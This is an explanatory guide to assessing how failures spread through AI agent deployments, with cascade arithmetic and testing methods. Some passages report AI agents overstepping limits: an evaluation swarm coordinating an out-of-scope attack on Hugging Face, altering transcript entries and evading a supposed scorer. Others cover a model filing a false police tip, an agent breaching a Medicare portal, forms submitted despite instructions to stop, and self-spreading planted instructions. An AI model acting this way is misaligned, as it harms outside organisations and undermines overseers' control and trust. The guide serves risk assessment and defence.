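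Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 am, but other systems kept failing. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, has a program that manages the physical machines through temporary leases. The checks that keep these leases active depend on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before they finished, and the repeated attempts added to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It also fits the definition of a metastable failure, because it continued after the original cause was gone.

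Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am they began limiting new work and restarting selected parts of the management system, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 am the system had leases on all the physical machines again.

A backlog of network settings then delayed connections to newly started servers. Some machines failed automated health checks only because their settings had not arrived, and other automation took working capacity out of service. Engineers disabled part of that automation at 9:36 am. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 pm, almost 12 hours after the addresses were repaired, although some customers' data-analysis systems stayed down until the next morning. The Pragmatic Engineer points out that AWS's summary does not address why recovery took so long.

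The summary mentions only conventional automation, but an AI agent with write access to the address records could have caused the same loss with one wrong deletion. An agent could also have repeated the first Enactor's mistake by reading a system's state, spending several minutes on other steps and then acting on information that may be outdated. The receiving system can prevent this by checking, as it makes the update, that its state hasn't changed since the agent read it.

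During the recovery, an agent told to start as many servers as possible might have retried failed launches or lifted the limits on new work. The engineers recovered the service by limiting both retries and new work.

A login failure can also prevent a deployer from stopping an agent through its cloud provider. For more than an hour and a half, some customers had trouble signing in to the AWS control panel, while virtual servers that were already running kept working normally. An agent on one of those servers could have continued to act while the staff responsible for it were unable to sign in and stop it. The deployer needs a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the same login system.

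### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties make accidents of this kind inevitable in some systems. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, in which one step follows another with little delay, slack or chance to substitute something else. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they can still be rare.

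Both properties have to be present. A university has complex interactions, but a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. The ways a dam can fail are easier to understand, even though it is tightly coupled. The Amazon outage had both properties, since two safeguards interacted in an unexpected way and DynamoDB's addresses disappeared immediately.

Perrow also thought the two properties call for incompatible kinds of management. Complex interaction requires people close to the problem to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan immediately. Adding safeguards may not solve this, because each one adds more interactions.

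Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, objected, citing their studies of organisations such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which operate hazardous, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes, and letting the most knowledgeable person decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons, and found enough near misses to doubt that a good safety record proved the system safe.

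The dispute is hard to settle, partly because Perrow gave no precise way to measure either property and predicted no accident rate that could be tested. But the Berkeley findings are little reassurance to an ordinary deployer, because a carrier crew practises the same dangerous operation every day, while most firms have never rehearsed a serious failure of their agent. The agent's behaviour may also change with the next model update.

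Loosening the coupling is more realistic for most firms. The wholesaler could hold the agent's orders for four hours before sending them to suppliers. The delay would give staff time to catch a mistake even if they had not foreseen how it could happen.

### Where the models fail for real software

The network models assume every connection is known, which is rarely true of a firm's software. During the Amazon outage, customers in every AWS region were unable to use one type of login to run queries in Redshift, a data-analysis service. These logins failed because Redshift looked up user groups through the Northern Virginia region, which AWS describes as a defect. A map that treated the regions as independent would have missed this connection.

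The models also leave out repair, so a failed node in Motter and Lai's model or a failed component in Watts's never recovers. This can greatly overstate the damage from a failure that spreads over several hours, since people have time to intervene, but it matters less when the failure spreads in seconds. But a model without repair also can't represent the problems that recovery itself can cause, such as the rush to renew leases at EC2.

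Components in real software differ more than the models allow. Watts concedes that random networks are not very realistic, and Buldyrev and colleagues pair every node with exactly one partner. Motter and Lai give nodes different loads, but they measure damage by counting the nodes that remain connected. An archive of old invoices and a payroll system would each count as one node, although losing the payroll system for a week would be far more serious.

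Finally, the models treat a component as either working or failed. When AWS's customer support system lost its usual region, it switched to another one as planned. It was also designed to bypass an account-data system if requests to it failed, but the account-data system returned invalid answers, and the support system blocked legitimate customers. Safeguards that detect failed requests can miss wrong answers, and AI agents can make such errors harder to catch by passing them on in ordinary, plausible sentences.

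Testing can fill some of these gaps. Google recommends making components unavailable to see what else fails, and checking whether a service recovers from overload without human help. The wholesaler could disconnect the stock database in a test copy of its systems, note which programs stop, and then reconnect it under a full day's load. It should also have the test database return wrong stock figures to find out which programs accept them. The assessor then adds any dependencies these tests reveal to the map before estimating how far a failure would spread.

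## How failures spread between AI agents

Ordinary software often rejects a message it cannot process. If the wholesaler's ordering software expects a number and receives the word "plenty", it returns an error and somebody can investigate. An AI agent that receives the same word will probably conclude that no order is necessary and continue. This flexibility makes agents useful for untidy emails and half-finished notes, but a wrong message triggers no error as long as it is plausible.

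In what Reid and colleagues call a *cascading reliability failure*, one agent makes a mistake, the next accepts it as valid input, and the consequences often grow with each step. They list letting agents exchange free text as a *risk factor*, a condition that makes failure more likely but is not itself a failure.

A firm can have this problem without planning a multi-agent system. In conversations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding tools that start helper agents. But agents working for different employees can interact through shared documents, calendars and code. The assessor should look for anything on the map that one agent can write to and another can read, and add a "can instruct" arrow from the first agent to the second.

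### Ambiguous handoffs

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney for a conference. All the messages in the chain are accurate, but the chatbot's short summary to a booking agent leaves out the departure city and the fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

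If the chatbot had to fill in a form with a field for each of these details, the booking agent would see the blanks and ask for the missing details. Reid and colleagues consider such structured handoffs one of the most effective technical measures a deployer can take. A form still can't show whether the departure city is correct, and an agent that has to complete every field may make up an answer. The form should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer.

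An empirical study traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination between the agents. Some agents acted against their own stated reasoning or drifted from the task, while others withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. The one-in-three figure is a share of failures, so a deployer cannot use it to estimate how often a system will fail.

Agents can also pass on too much information in a handoff. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which agents summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions. If the wholesaler's agent negotiates with two suppliers in one long conversation, it could reveal one supplier's prices to the other.

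### Why 99% reliability per step misleads

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agents get each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, nobody corrects them and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Agents that look excellent on single steps can therefore fail most long tasks. The calculation changes if something checks the work. If a check after each step corrects a share c of the errors, the chance of a correct result becomes (1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))¹⁰⁰:

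| Share of errors corrected at each step | Chance that the whole task is right |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A single check at the end is less effective. Suppose it rejects 90% of wrong results, never rejects a right one, and sends each rejected task back to the start. Getting a result that passes will take 2.3 attempts on average, and about 85% of the results that pass will be right. That may be good enough for a written summary. But if step 40 pays a supplier, each rejected attempt may already have sent a payment.

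Errors may also depend on one another. If 1% of tasks contain a strange product code that makes every step fail, and the agents handle all other tasks perfectly, each step is right 99% of the time and 99% of whole tasks succeed, which is more than multiplying the step scores would predict. An early mistake can have the opposite effect by making later steps more likely to go wrong. The deployer will get a better estimate by running whole tasks and counting successes than by multiplying the scores for single steps.

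Later agents in a chain may not provide much of a check on earlier ones. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, so an assessor should not assume that adding a critic will correct most mistakes. Checking the plan is probably the best use of a human reviewer's time.

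The arrangement of the agents also affects how many of them receive an error. A coordinator that gives work to five agents and compares their results may catch a mistake by one of them. But if the coordinator misreads the task, all five do the wrong job, and their matching results seem to confirm that the work is correct.

### Borrowed authority

Language models generally do not learn in training to check whether the sender of a request has the authority to make it. An honest mistake by one agent can therefore turn another into a confused deputy, like the procurement agent described earlier.

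If the wholesaler's stock agent misreads a count, it could get the ordering agent to buy stock that nobody approved, just as the trainee could. If the request passes through two more agents first, the ordering agent sees only the name of the last agent. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority at each handoff and checking it again at every sensitive action.

An agent that can start other agents may be able to give them permissions it lacks itself, and they may keep running after someone stops it. When the assessor records how long it takes to stop an agent, they should include the time needed to find and stop the agents it started.

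### Shared files and memory

Agents can mislead one another without exchanging messages. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the 93 contacts.

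From then on, the agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

The loss here was only wasted time, but a file like this could do more harm in a business. If an agent wrongly records that a supplier has passed a safety inspection, purchasing agents may rely on that entry for months. Correcting the agent that wrote it would not remove the entry. For every shared file or memory, the assessor should find out which agents can write to it, whether readers can tell an agent's note from a verified record, and how staff would find everything that relied on a false entry.

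### Agents that make the same mistake

A deployer might have several agents answer the same question and accept the answer they agree on. This works poorly if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, a problem that Reid and colleagues call *false consensus*. They cite an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

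Suppose the wholesaler has two agents read every invoice and pays only if they report the same amount. Each misreads 5% of invoices. If their misreadings are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of invoices, and if they report the same wrong amount in 60% of those cases, the firm will pay a wrong amount on 0.15% of invoices. If both agents instead use the same model and the second repeats half of the first one's misreadings, the firm will pay a wrong amount on about 2.5% of invoices. That is nearly 17 times as many as with independent misreadings, and half as many as with one agent.

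Agents may also agree because they have seen one another's answers. Reid and colleagues report that Weng and colleagues found that a range of leading models tended to conform to the majority. Zhu and colleagues found that conformity was closely related to an agent's confidence in its first answer. Having every agent answer before seeing the others' answers should reduce this effect, but it cannot remove mistakes the models already share.

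Using models from different developers can reduce shared mistakes but does not always prevent them. The AI Village agents came from different companies and still accepted the invented list.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A message can also contain an instruction to pass it on. In 2024 Lee and Tiwari named this *prompt infection*. An agent reads planted text, acts on it and sends it to other agents, which do the same. More recently, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts to plant instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, over 72 hours. Sixty of them were duplicate posts from one actor. The count does not measure how many agents obeyed.

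Planted instructions involve an attacker and belong mainly in the security assessment. But an agent's own mistake can spread the same way. If an agent misreads a recall notice and writes "stop all orders from this supplier and tell the other agents", that message could halt a whole department's purchasing.

### One organisation or several

Reid and colleagues distinguish *singular governance*, in which one organisation controls every agent, from *federated governance*, in which several organisations' agents work under shared rules. They treat the open internet, where no authority covers all the agents, as a third case.

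When the wholesaler runs all the agents itself (singular governance), it can test them together, read all their logs and stop them all. If a supplier uses its own agent to process the wholesaler's orders, the wholesaler can't do any of this with that agent. Structured forms also become less reliable, because "deadline" might mean the dispatch date to one firm and the arrival date to the other. Once the supplier's agent has accepted an order, the wholesaler needs the supplier's cooperation to cancel it.

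Agents with different owners can also cause harm even when each does what its owner asked. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. They were not based on language models, so the figure may not apply to current agents. But if a deployer's pricing agent raised margins in the same way, the deployer would profit while its customers paid more, and an assessment that listed only the deployer's losses would miss the harm.

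A deployer can enter a federated arrangement without changing anything. If a supplier starts using an agent instead of a clerk to read incoming orders, the wholesaler's ordering agent becomes part of a multi-agent system. The wholesaler could require suppliers to announce such changes, and could repeat its risk assessment after each announcement.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation formed a group and attacked a real company. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can exploit a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. But they shared a service for installing software, and on 8 July some of them began using it to leave one another messages.

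METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents on this unsanctioned message board at about 1,200, and the number of messages and files at more than 70,000. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Several things spread between them:

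- **Credentials.** One agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them for the others.
- **Techniques.** After one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers and another posted a confirmation, hundreds of agents left other work to join the attack.
- **Assignments.** One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it.
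- **A false belief.** Within hours, agents had worked out the answers they needed to submit. But they had concluded from the evaluation's published paper that a scorer would also read their records and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up this check.

The false belief shows how serious an error can become when agents pass it on as text. The agent that started the board described the strict scorer to its successor as an established fact, and the successor assigned other agents to find ways around it. METR believes the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers they already had.

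Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope. They expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

The damage then reached ordinary systems. In a technical report published the same day as METR's, OpenAI states that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for the site. The agents also obtained production credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's computing infrastructure. One agent proposed a change to a private repository, but it never became part of the live software.

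Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. Its staff had noticed an earlier message board on 27 June and advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary.

The two reports agree on most of the events, but differ on several points:

| Question | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
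| Did agents alter their records? | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, all apparently small tests |
| How many tasks were impossible? | No model had ever solved 198 of 898 (22%) | The evaluation's creators estimated 30–40% |
| What period does the report cover? | May to July, including attacks on OpenAI's own systems | Mainly 7–13 July |

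METR's explanation of the motive fits the events better, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. The disagreement about records is harder to resolve. The two organisations may have meant different copies of the records, but METR thought a real scorer would use transcripts like its own. Either way, the altered entries are another reason to keep agents from writing to the logs used to check their behaviour.

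One weakness of METR's findings is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because the transcripts were too long for people to read. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second agent asked to review the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no specific case of the model lying, but could not rule it out.

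An ordinary deployment is much less likely to produce an attack like this. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and all the agents had hacking tasks and reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions from its products reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it measured the reduction in the same evaluation rather than in office work.

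How the agents became connected is more relevant to other firms. To connect, they needed only the access that let them install software. An assessor who treated the 1,200 agents as separate small risks would have badly underestimated what they could do together. Agents that can write to the same service should count as one group unless a test shows that they cannot exchange information through it.

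### When an ordinary fault misleads agents

Failures can also start in ordinary software and spread to agents. OpenAI traced its agents' habit of leaving messages partly to a training task in May that required a protein database file the agents could not reach. One agent left a note in the software-installation service asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI also found that the models involved were especially likely to probe their surroundings when a tool or internet connection was not working as expected.

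The effects then reached ordinary software again late on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, when heavy use by agents made the installation service unavailable.

Stale data can cause a similar problem at the wholesaler. Suppose the stock feed freezes and keeps showing 20 units of an item whose target is 100. The ordering agent checks every hour and orders 80 units each time, because its earlier orders never appear in the count. After six hours it has ordered 480 units. As in a retry storm, the agent repeats an action that seems to have failed, but here every repetition is a valid order.

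Suppose the agent also writes "exceptional demand" in a shared file, and a pricing agent reads the note and raises the price. When the feed recovers, the stock count will be correct, but the extra orders, the note and the higher price will remain. The wholesaler could prevent much of this by having the ordering software reject any order based on a stock count more than 15 minutes old and subtract units already on order from each new request.

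Reid and colleagues recommend testing for such problems by introducing faults where agents hand over work, retrieve data or call tools, and measuring whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. The wholesaler could freeze the stock feed in a test copy of its systems for six hours and count the orders. It should then restore the feed and look for notes, prices and orders that are still wrong.

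## Estimating how far a failure would spread

A failure's *reach* is the set of systems and people it can affect. The map shows the outer limit of that set, but the assessor also needs to estimate how much of it a failure would affect, how quickly, and how much of the damage staff could undo. The assessor can make a rough estimate with a table and some arithmetic, then replace the guesses with test results.

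### Tracing one action

The assessor picks one action from a scenario and follows its effects one connection at a time. Suppose the wholesaler's agent orders 40,000 units of an item instead of 400:

| Effect | Follows from | Chance | Delay | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ordering software accepts the order | The agent's action | 100% | Seconds | Yes, staff can cancel |
| 2. The supplier dispatches the goods | 1 | 90% | 6 hours | Only by paying for their return |
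| 3. The delivery blocks the warehouse | 2 | 80% | 1 day | Yes, in about a week |
| 4. Customers get their goods late | 3 | 70% | 1 day | No |
| 5. The supplier runs out and lets down its other customers | 2 | 50% | 1 day | No |

Each chance is conditional on the previous effect happening, so the assessor can multiply the chances along a path. The chance of late deliveries is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. The delays show that staff have only six hours to prevent late deliveries cheaply, even though customers notice nothing for two days.

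The chances of a failure spreading should come from tests or past records. Without either, the assessor can enter 100% until somebody produces evidence for a lower figure. If two independent paths lead to the same system, the chance that the failure reaches it by at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so chances of 50% and 40% combine to give 70%. The assessor can stop tracing a path where a test has shown that something blocks the failure, or where the remaining chance is too small to affect the decision even if the loss were very large.

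The trace has to continue past the organisation's boundary, as the fifth effect does. Sometimes the first step is already outside that boundary. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police website flagged the tip as spam and that homicide investigators never received it.

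The connection between the web form and the investigators should not be estimated at 0%, because the department did not explain why the tip went to spam, and one blocked message is very little evidence that the next would be blocked too. The US State Department also received 20 incomplete visa applications from an Anthropic agent and processed none of them, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). In both cases, someone else controlled the barrier and could change it without telling Anthropic.

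### The simplest estimate of size

The assessor can make a first estimate of the total number of failures using only R, the average number of further failures that one failed component causes directly. If a component has four connections and each passes the failure on 20% of the time, R is 0.8.

The first failure causes R more on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

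1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

| R | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.98 | 50 |

When R is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the expected total. An assessor who estimates 0.95 when the true value is 0.98 will expect 20 failures instead of 50. At 1 or above, the formula no longer works (an R of 1.5 would give a total of −2), and the failure could spread through most of what it can reach. It might still die out early by luck, but the deployer shouldn't plan on that.

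### Systems of different kinds

A single R treats every component alike. A failed database usually does more damage than a failed reporting tool, so a better estimate uses a separate number for each pair of types. Suppose a large firm has many AI agents, databases and ordinary programs, and its assessor estimates these averages:

| Further failures in | Caused by one failed agent | Caused by one failed database | Caused by one failed program |
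|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Databases | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Programs | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

These nine numbers form a matrix, K. If one agent fails, the expected totals of failed agents (a), databases (d) and programs (p) have to satisfy three equations:

- a = 1 + 0.2a + 0.4d
- d = 0.5a + 0.1p
- p = 1.0d + 0.2p

The 1 in the first equation represents the original failure. The solution is a = 1.75, d = 1 and p = 1.25, for a total of four failures. The matrix (I − K)⁻¹, which is the matrix version of 1/(1 − R), gives the answers for every starting point at once. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

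| Expected total | Starting with an agent | Starting with a database | Starting with a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1.75 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Databases | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Programs | 1.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All | 4 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

One failed database directly causes 1.4 further failures, but the total stays small because most of those are in programs, and failed programs cause little further damage. For failures to die out, the largest eigenvalue of K must be below 1, and here it is about 0.66. This eigenvalue is the factor by which failures eventually grow or shrink from one round to the next. Averaging the three columns into a single R of 0.8 would have given a total of five for every starting point, which is far too high for a failure that starts in a program.

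The totals are more useful when the assessor adds costs. If a failed agent costs $2,000 to fix, a database $50,000 and a program $10,000, a failure that starts in one agent costs $66,000 on average, or 33 times the cost of fixing that agent alone. The assessor can also use the matrix to see which connection to work on. If the firm reduced the number of databases damaged by each failed agent from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected cost would fall to about $12,000.

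These estimates assume that each failure spreads independently of the others, that there are always more components left to fail, and that the numbers in K stay the same throughout the failure. The second assumption overstates the damage in a small firm, where the estimate can be 1.75 failed agents even if the firm has only one. K can include a loop, such as one in which an agent damages a database and another agent then relies on the bad data, but only if the effect weakens with each round. This excludes loops that get stronger, such as retry storms.

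### When the arithmetic is not enough

The five-copy database described earlier accepts changes until it loses three copies. Losing one copy causes no further failures, so an assessor who tested single failures would measure an R of 0 and expect one failure in total. Losing three at once would stop every program that writes to the database. Assessors need a simulation to estimate the spread of failures that involve thresholds, overload or retries, or that staff might interrupt partway through.

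The simplest simulation is a short program that contains the map, the chance that a failure crosses each connection, the time it takes to cross, and each component's spare capacity. Each run starts with one failure and draws a random number at each connection to decide whether the failure passes on. The program tracks the elapsed time and ends the run when nothing more fails or when staff would have stopped the failure. After 10,000 runs, the assessor might find that half the failures stay in one system and 1% close the warehouse. More runs will not reveal a connection missing from the map.

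### Time to spread and time to stop

The assessor compares how long the failure takes to cause irreversible harm with how long staff take to notice it, decide what to do and stop it. In the trace of the 40,000 units, the goods leave after six hours. If staff review orders at nine each morning and the agent places this one at ten, nobody will look at it for 23 hours, so the assessor should not count the morning review as protection against this loss.

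A fault may also keep producing new failures until someone fixes it. If it produces them at a steady rate, the expected total is

failures started per day × days until someone stops the fault × 1/(1 − R)

With one false supplier record a day and an R of 0.8, the wholesaler would have 35 failures after a week and 360 after 72 days. If the number of failures instead doubled every ten minutes, one failure would become 64 after an hour and 4,096 after two hours, unless the components ran out first. Stopping the spread after one hour instead of two would prevent more than 98% of those failures.

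Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip that its model had sent on 18 July, and told the police nine days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police department accepted that its safeguards had limited the impact but called the delay unacceptable.

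Australia waited slightly longer to hear about a breach of a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to Medicare's statistics portal, read internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which make it possible to split the delay into stages:

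| Stage | Australian dates (2026) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI had recorded it but not told the agency | Until 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency had not seen OpenAI's email | Until 11 September | 1.5 days |
| The agency was investigating, with the portal still online | Until 15 September | 4 days |

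Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in. By Australian dates, the wait was 83 days. OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. The agency's own systems had not detected the breach, and Jose and Thomas (2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*) report that the government's investigation will examine why.

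A deployer therefore can't rely on an affected organisation to notice a failure and raise the alarm. It should also record whom to contact at each outside organisation on the trace, and how quickly that person is likely to respond. An email to a general inbox could go unread for the whole six hours before the supplier dispatches the goods.

These delays are not typical. Both agents were working for their developers, in a test or in internal research, and a firm that counts its stock every week would probably notice a bad order much sooner. Slow discoveries are also more likely to make the news. But an assessor can still use 72 days as a stress test, by asking whether the loss would be tolerable if nobody noticed the failure for that long.

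Stopping a problem can take much less time than discovering it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work through an access path that stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. This was misuse by people, but the same can happen with an agent. If discovery takes weeks, a faster off switch will barely reduce the total time the problem lasts.

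### Tests that replace guesses

The deployer can use several tests to check the connections, chances and delays in the trace. The safest come first:

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency tracing: record which systems exchange data during normal work | Connections missing from the map | Connections that systems use only at year-end or in an emergency |
| Fault injection: break something on purpose in a test copy | Whether a failure passes on, and how fast | Connections that the test copy lacks |
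| Simulation with the real agents | How an error grows over many exchanges | Anything the simulated environment leaves out |
| Shadow running: give the agent live data but let nothing act on its output | How often it would take a wrong first step | Everything that would follow that step |
| Limited pilot | Effects on real systems and customers | Effects that appear only at full scale |
| Exercise: have staff rehearse stopping a failure | Time to notice, decide and stop | How staff react when they aren't expecting a problem |

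*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Gradient Institute in Australia (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), recommends gathering evidence in stages and investigating any disagreement between the stages' results before going further. If a failure stays within one system in the simulation but reaches three in the pilot, the deployer should find out why before adding more users. The report covers agents within a single organisation and does not assess how severe the consequences would be, so the deployer has to estimate severity and any spread to other organisations itself.

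#### Simulating with real agents

Reid and colleagues think simulation may be the best way to study a multi-agent system before deployment. A simulation runs the real agents in an artificial environment. An agent's behaviour depends on what it has already seen, so it may respond quite differently to the same message after several rounds of work. Tests with single messages miss this. A simulation also lets the deployer add agents until the system's behaviour changes abruptly.

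The agents in the simulation should have the same model, instructions and tools as in the planned deployment, since even rewording the instructions can change the result. The simulated environment is harder to get right. A more detailed one may look realistic but still match the firm's systems poorly. A short run may also end before a slow failure develops.

To allow for these differences, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation. With a factor of five, a 2% rate becomes 10%. The size of the factor is a judgement. If the simulation produced no failures, the method fails because any multiple of zero is zero, and the 3/n rule gives a better upper bound. For a cascade, the assessor should apply the factor to R before calculating the total number of failures. If R is 0.5 in the simulation, the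 expected total is two failures. Doubling that total gives four, but doubling R raises it to 1, the point at which the failure may no longer die out.

#### Injecting a fault

Reid and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a number in a report, which leads other agents to buy materials, plan production and book transport to match. In a fault-injection test for the wholesaler, testers could plant one wrong stock figure, "105K units", in an isolated copy of the system and add up the resulting spending on materials, overtime and transport contracts. They would then give the bad plans to a supply chain manager and measure the *time to discovery*, which is how long the manager takes to trace the problem back to that figure.

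A deployer needs many of these tests to estimate R. Suppose the wholesaler injects 20 faults at one connection and six pass through. That suggests a 30% chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. If a component has three such connections, R could be between 0.4 and 1.6, so the wholesaler still doesn't know whether the failure would die out. Even 200 faults with 60 passing through would leave a range of about 0.7 to 1.1. Removing one of the three connections may take less work than measuring them all precisely.

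The manufacturer example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often fault injection finds real dependencies. A deployer can estimate what share of its own systems' dependencies a search finds by comparing two searches. Suppose dependency tracing finds 40 dependencies and fault injection finds 30, with 24 found by both. Tracing found 24 of fault injection's 30, or 80%, so its 40 are probably about 80% of a total of 50. Together the searches found 46, which leaves about four undiscovered. The real number could be higher because both methods may miss the same rarely used connections.

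#### Shadow running, pilots and exercises

In shadow running, the deployer has to make sure that the agent's output reaches no live system. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The wholesaler should likewise block the agent's connection to the ordering software during a shadow run, rather than only telling it to stop before placing orders.

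A pilot affects real systems, so the deployer should first limit the harm it can do, for example by restricting it to one product line and one supplier. Reid and colleagues warn that people may supervise agents more closely in a pilot than they will later, which could hide problems. The wholesaler could therefore run the pilot's last few weeks with only the supervision it plans to keep. It should also compare the results with the work of its purchasing clerks, who place wrong orders too, because the decision depends on the difference in risk between the agent and the clerks.

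An exercise can measure how quickly staff respond. With the owner's consent, someone might place a harmless wrong order at an unannounced time and record when anyone notices, who has the authority to stop the agent, and how long it takes to reach the supplier. The people who design these tests need some independence, because a project team with a deadline has a reason to choose easy tests. Reid and colleagues recommend either keeping testers separate from the development team or rewarding them for finding real weaknesses.

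### How estimates go wrong

Many traces end with a supplier's name. The wholesaler might list two delivery firms as backups for each other without knowing that both use the same outside service to plan their routes. The assessor should ask each important supplier which services it could not go a day without, and which AI models its agents use. If a supplier won't answer, the assessor can run the scenario as though the supplier and its backup failed at the same time.

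Customers of the same model can fail together even if they have no other connection. Suppose the wholesaler has three alternative suppliers, and each one's agent fails to process orders on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together on one day in a million. If all three agents use the same model, and half of each agent's failures come from a fault in the model that affects every customer at once, they will fail together on about one day in 200. The wholesaler's staff would also compete with the model's other customers for whatever supplies remained.

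Reid and colleagues suggest looking for shared weaknesses by giving several agents the same test cases, including kinds they have not seen before. In their example, five fraud-detection agents might disagree about familiar frauds but all approve a new one. Testers should compare the agents' decisions as well as their wording, because two agents can express the same mistake in different words. The wholesaler could run this test on its own agents, but it would need its suppliers' cooperation to test theirs.

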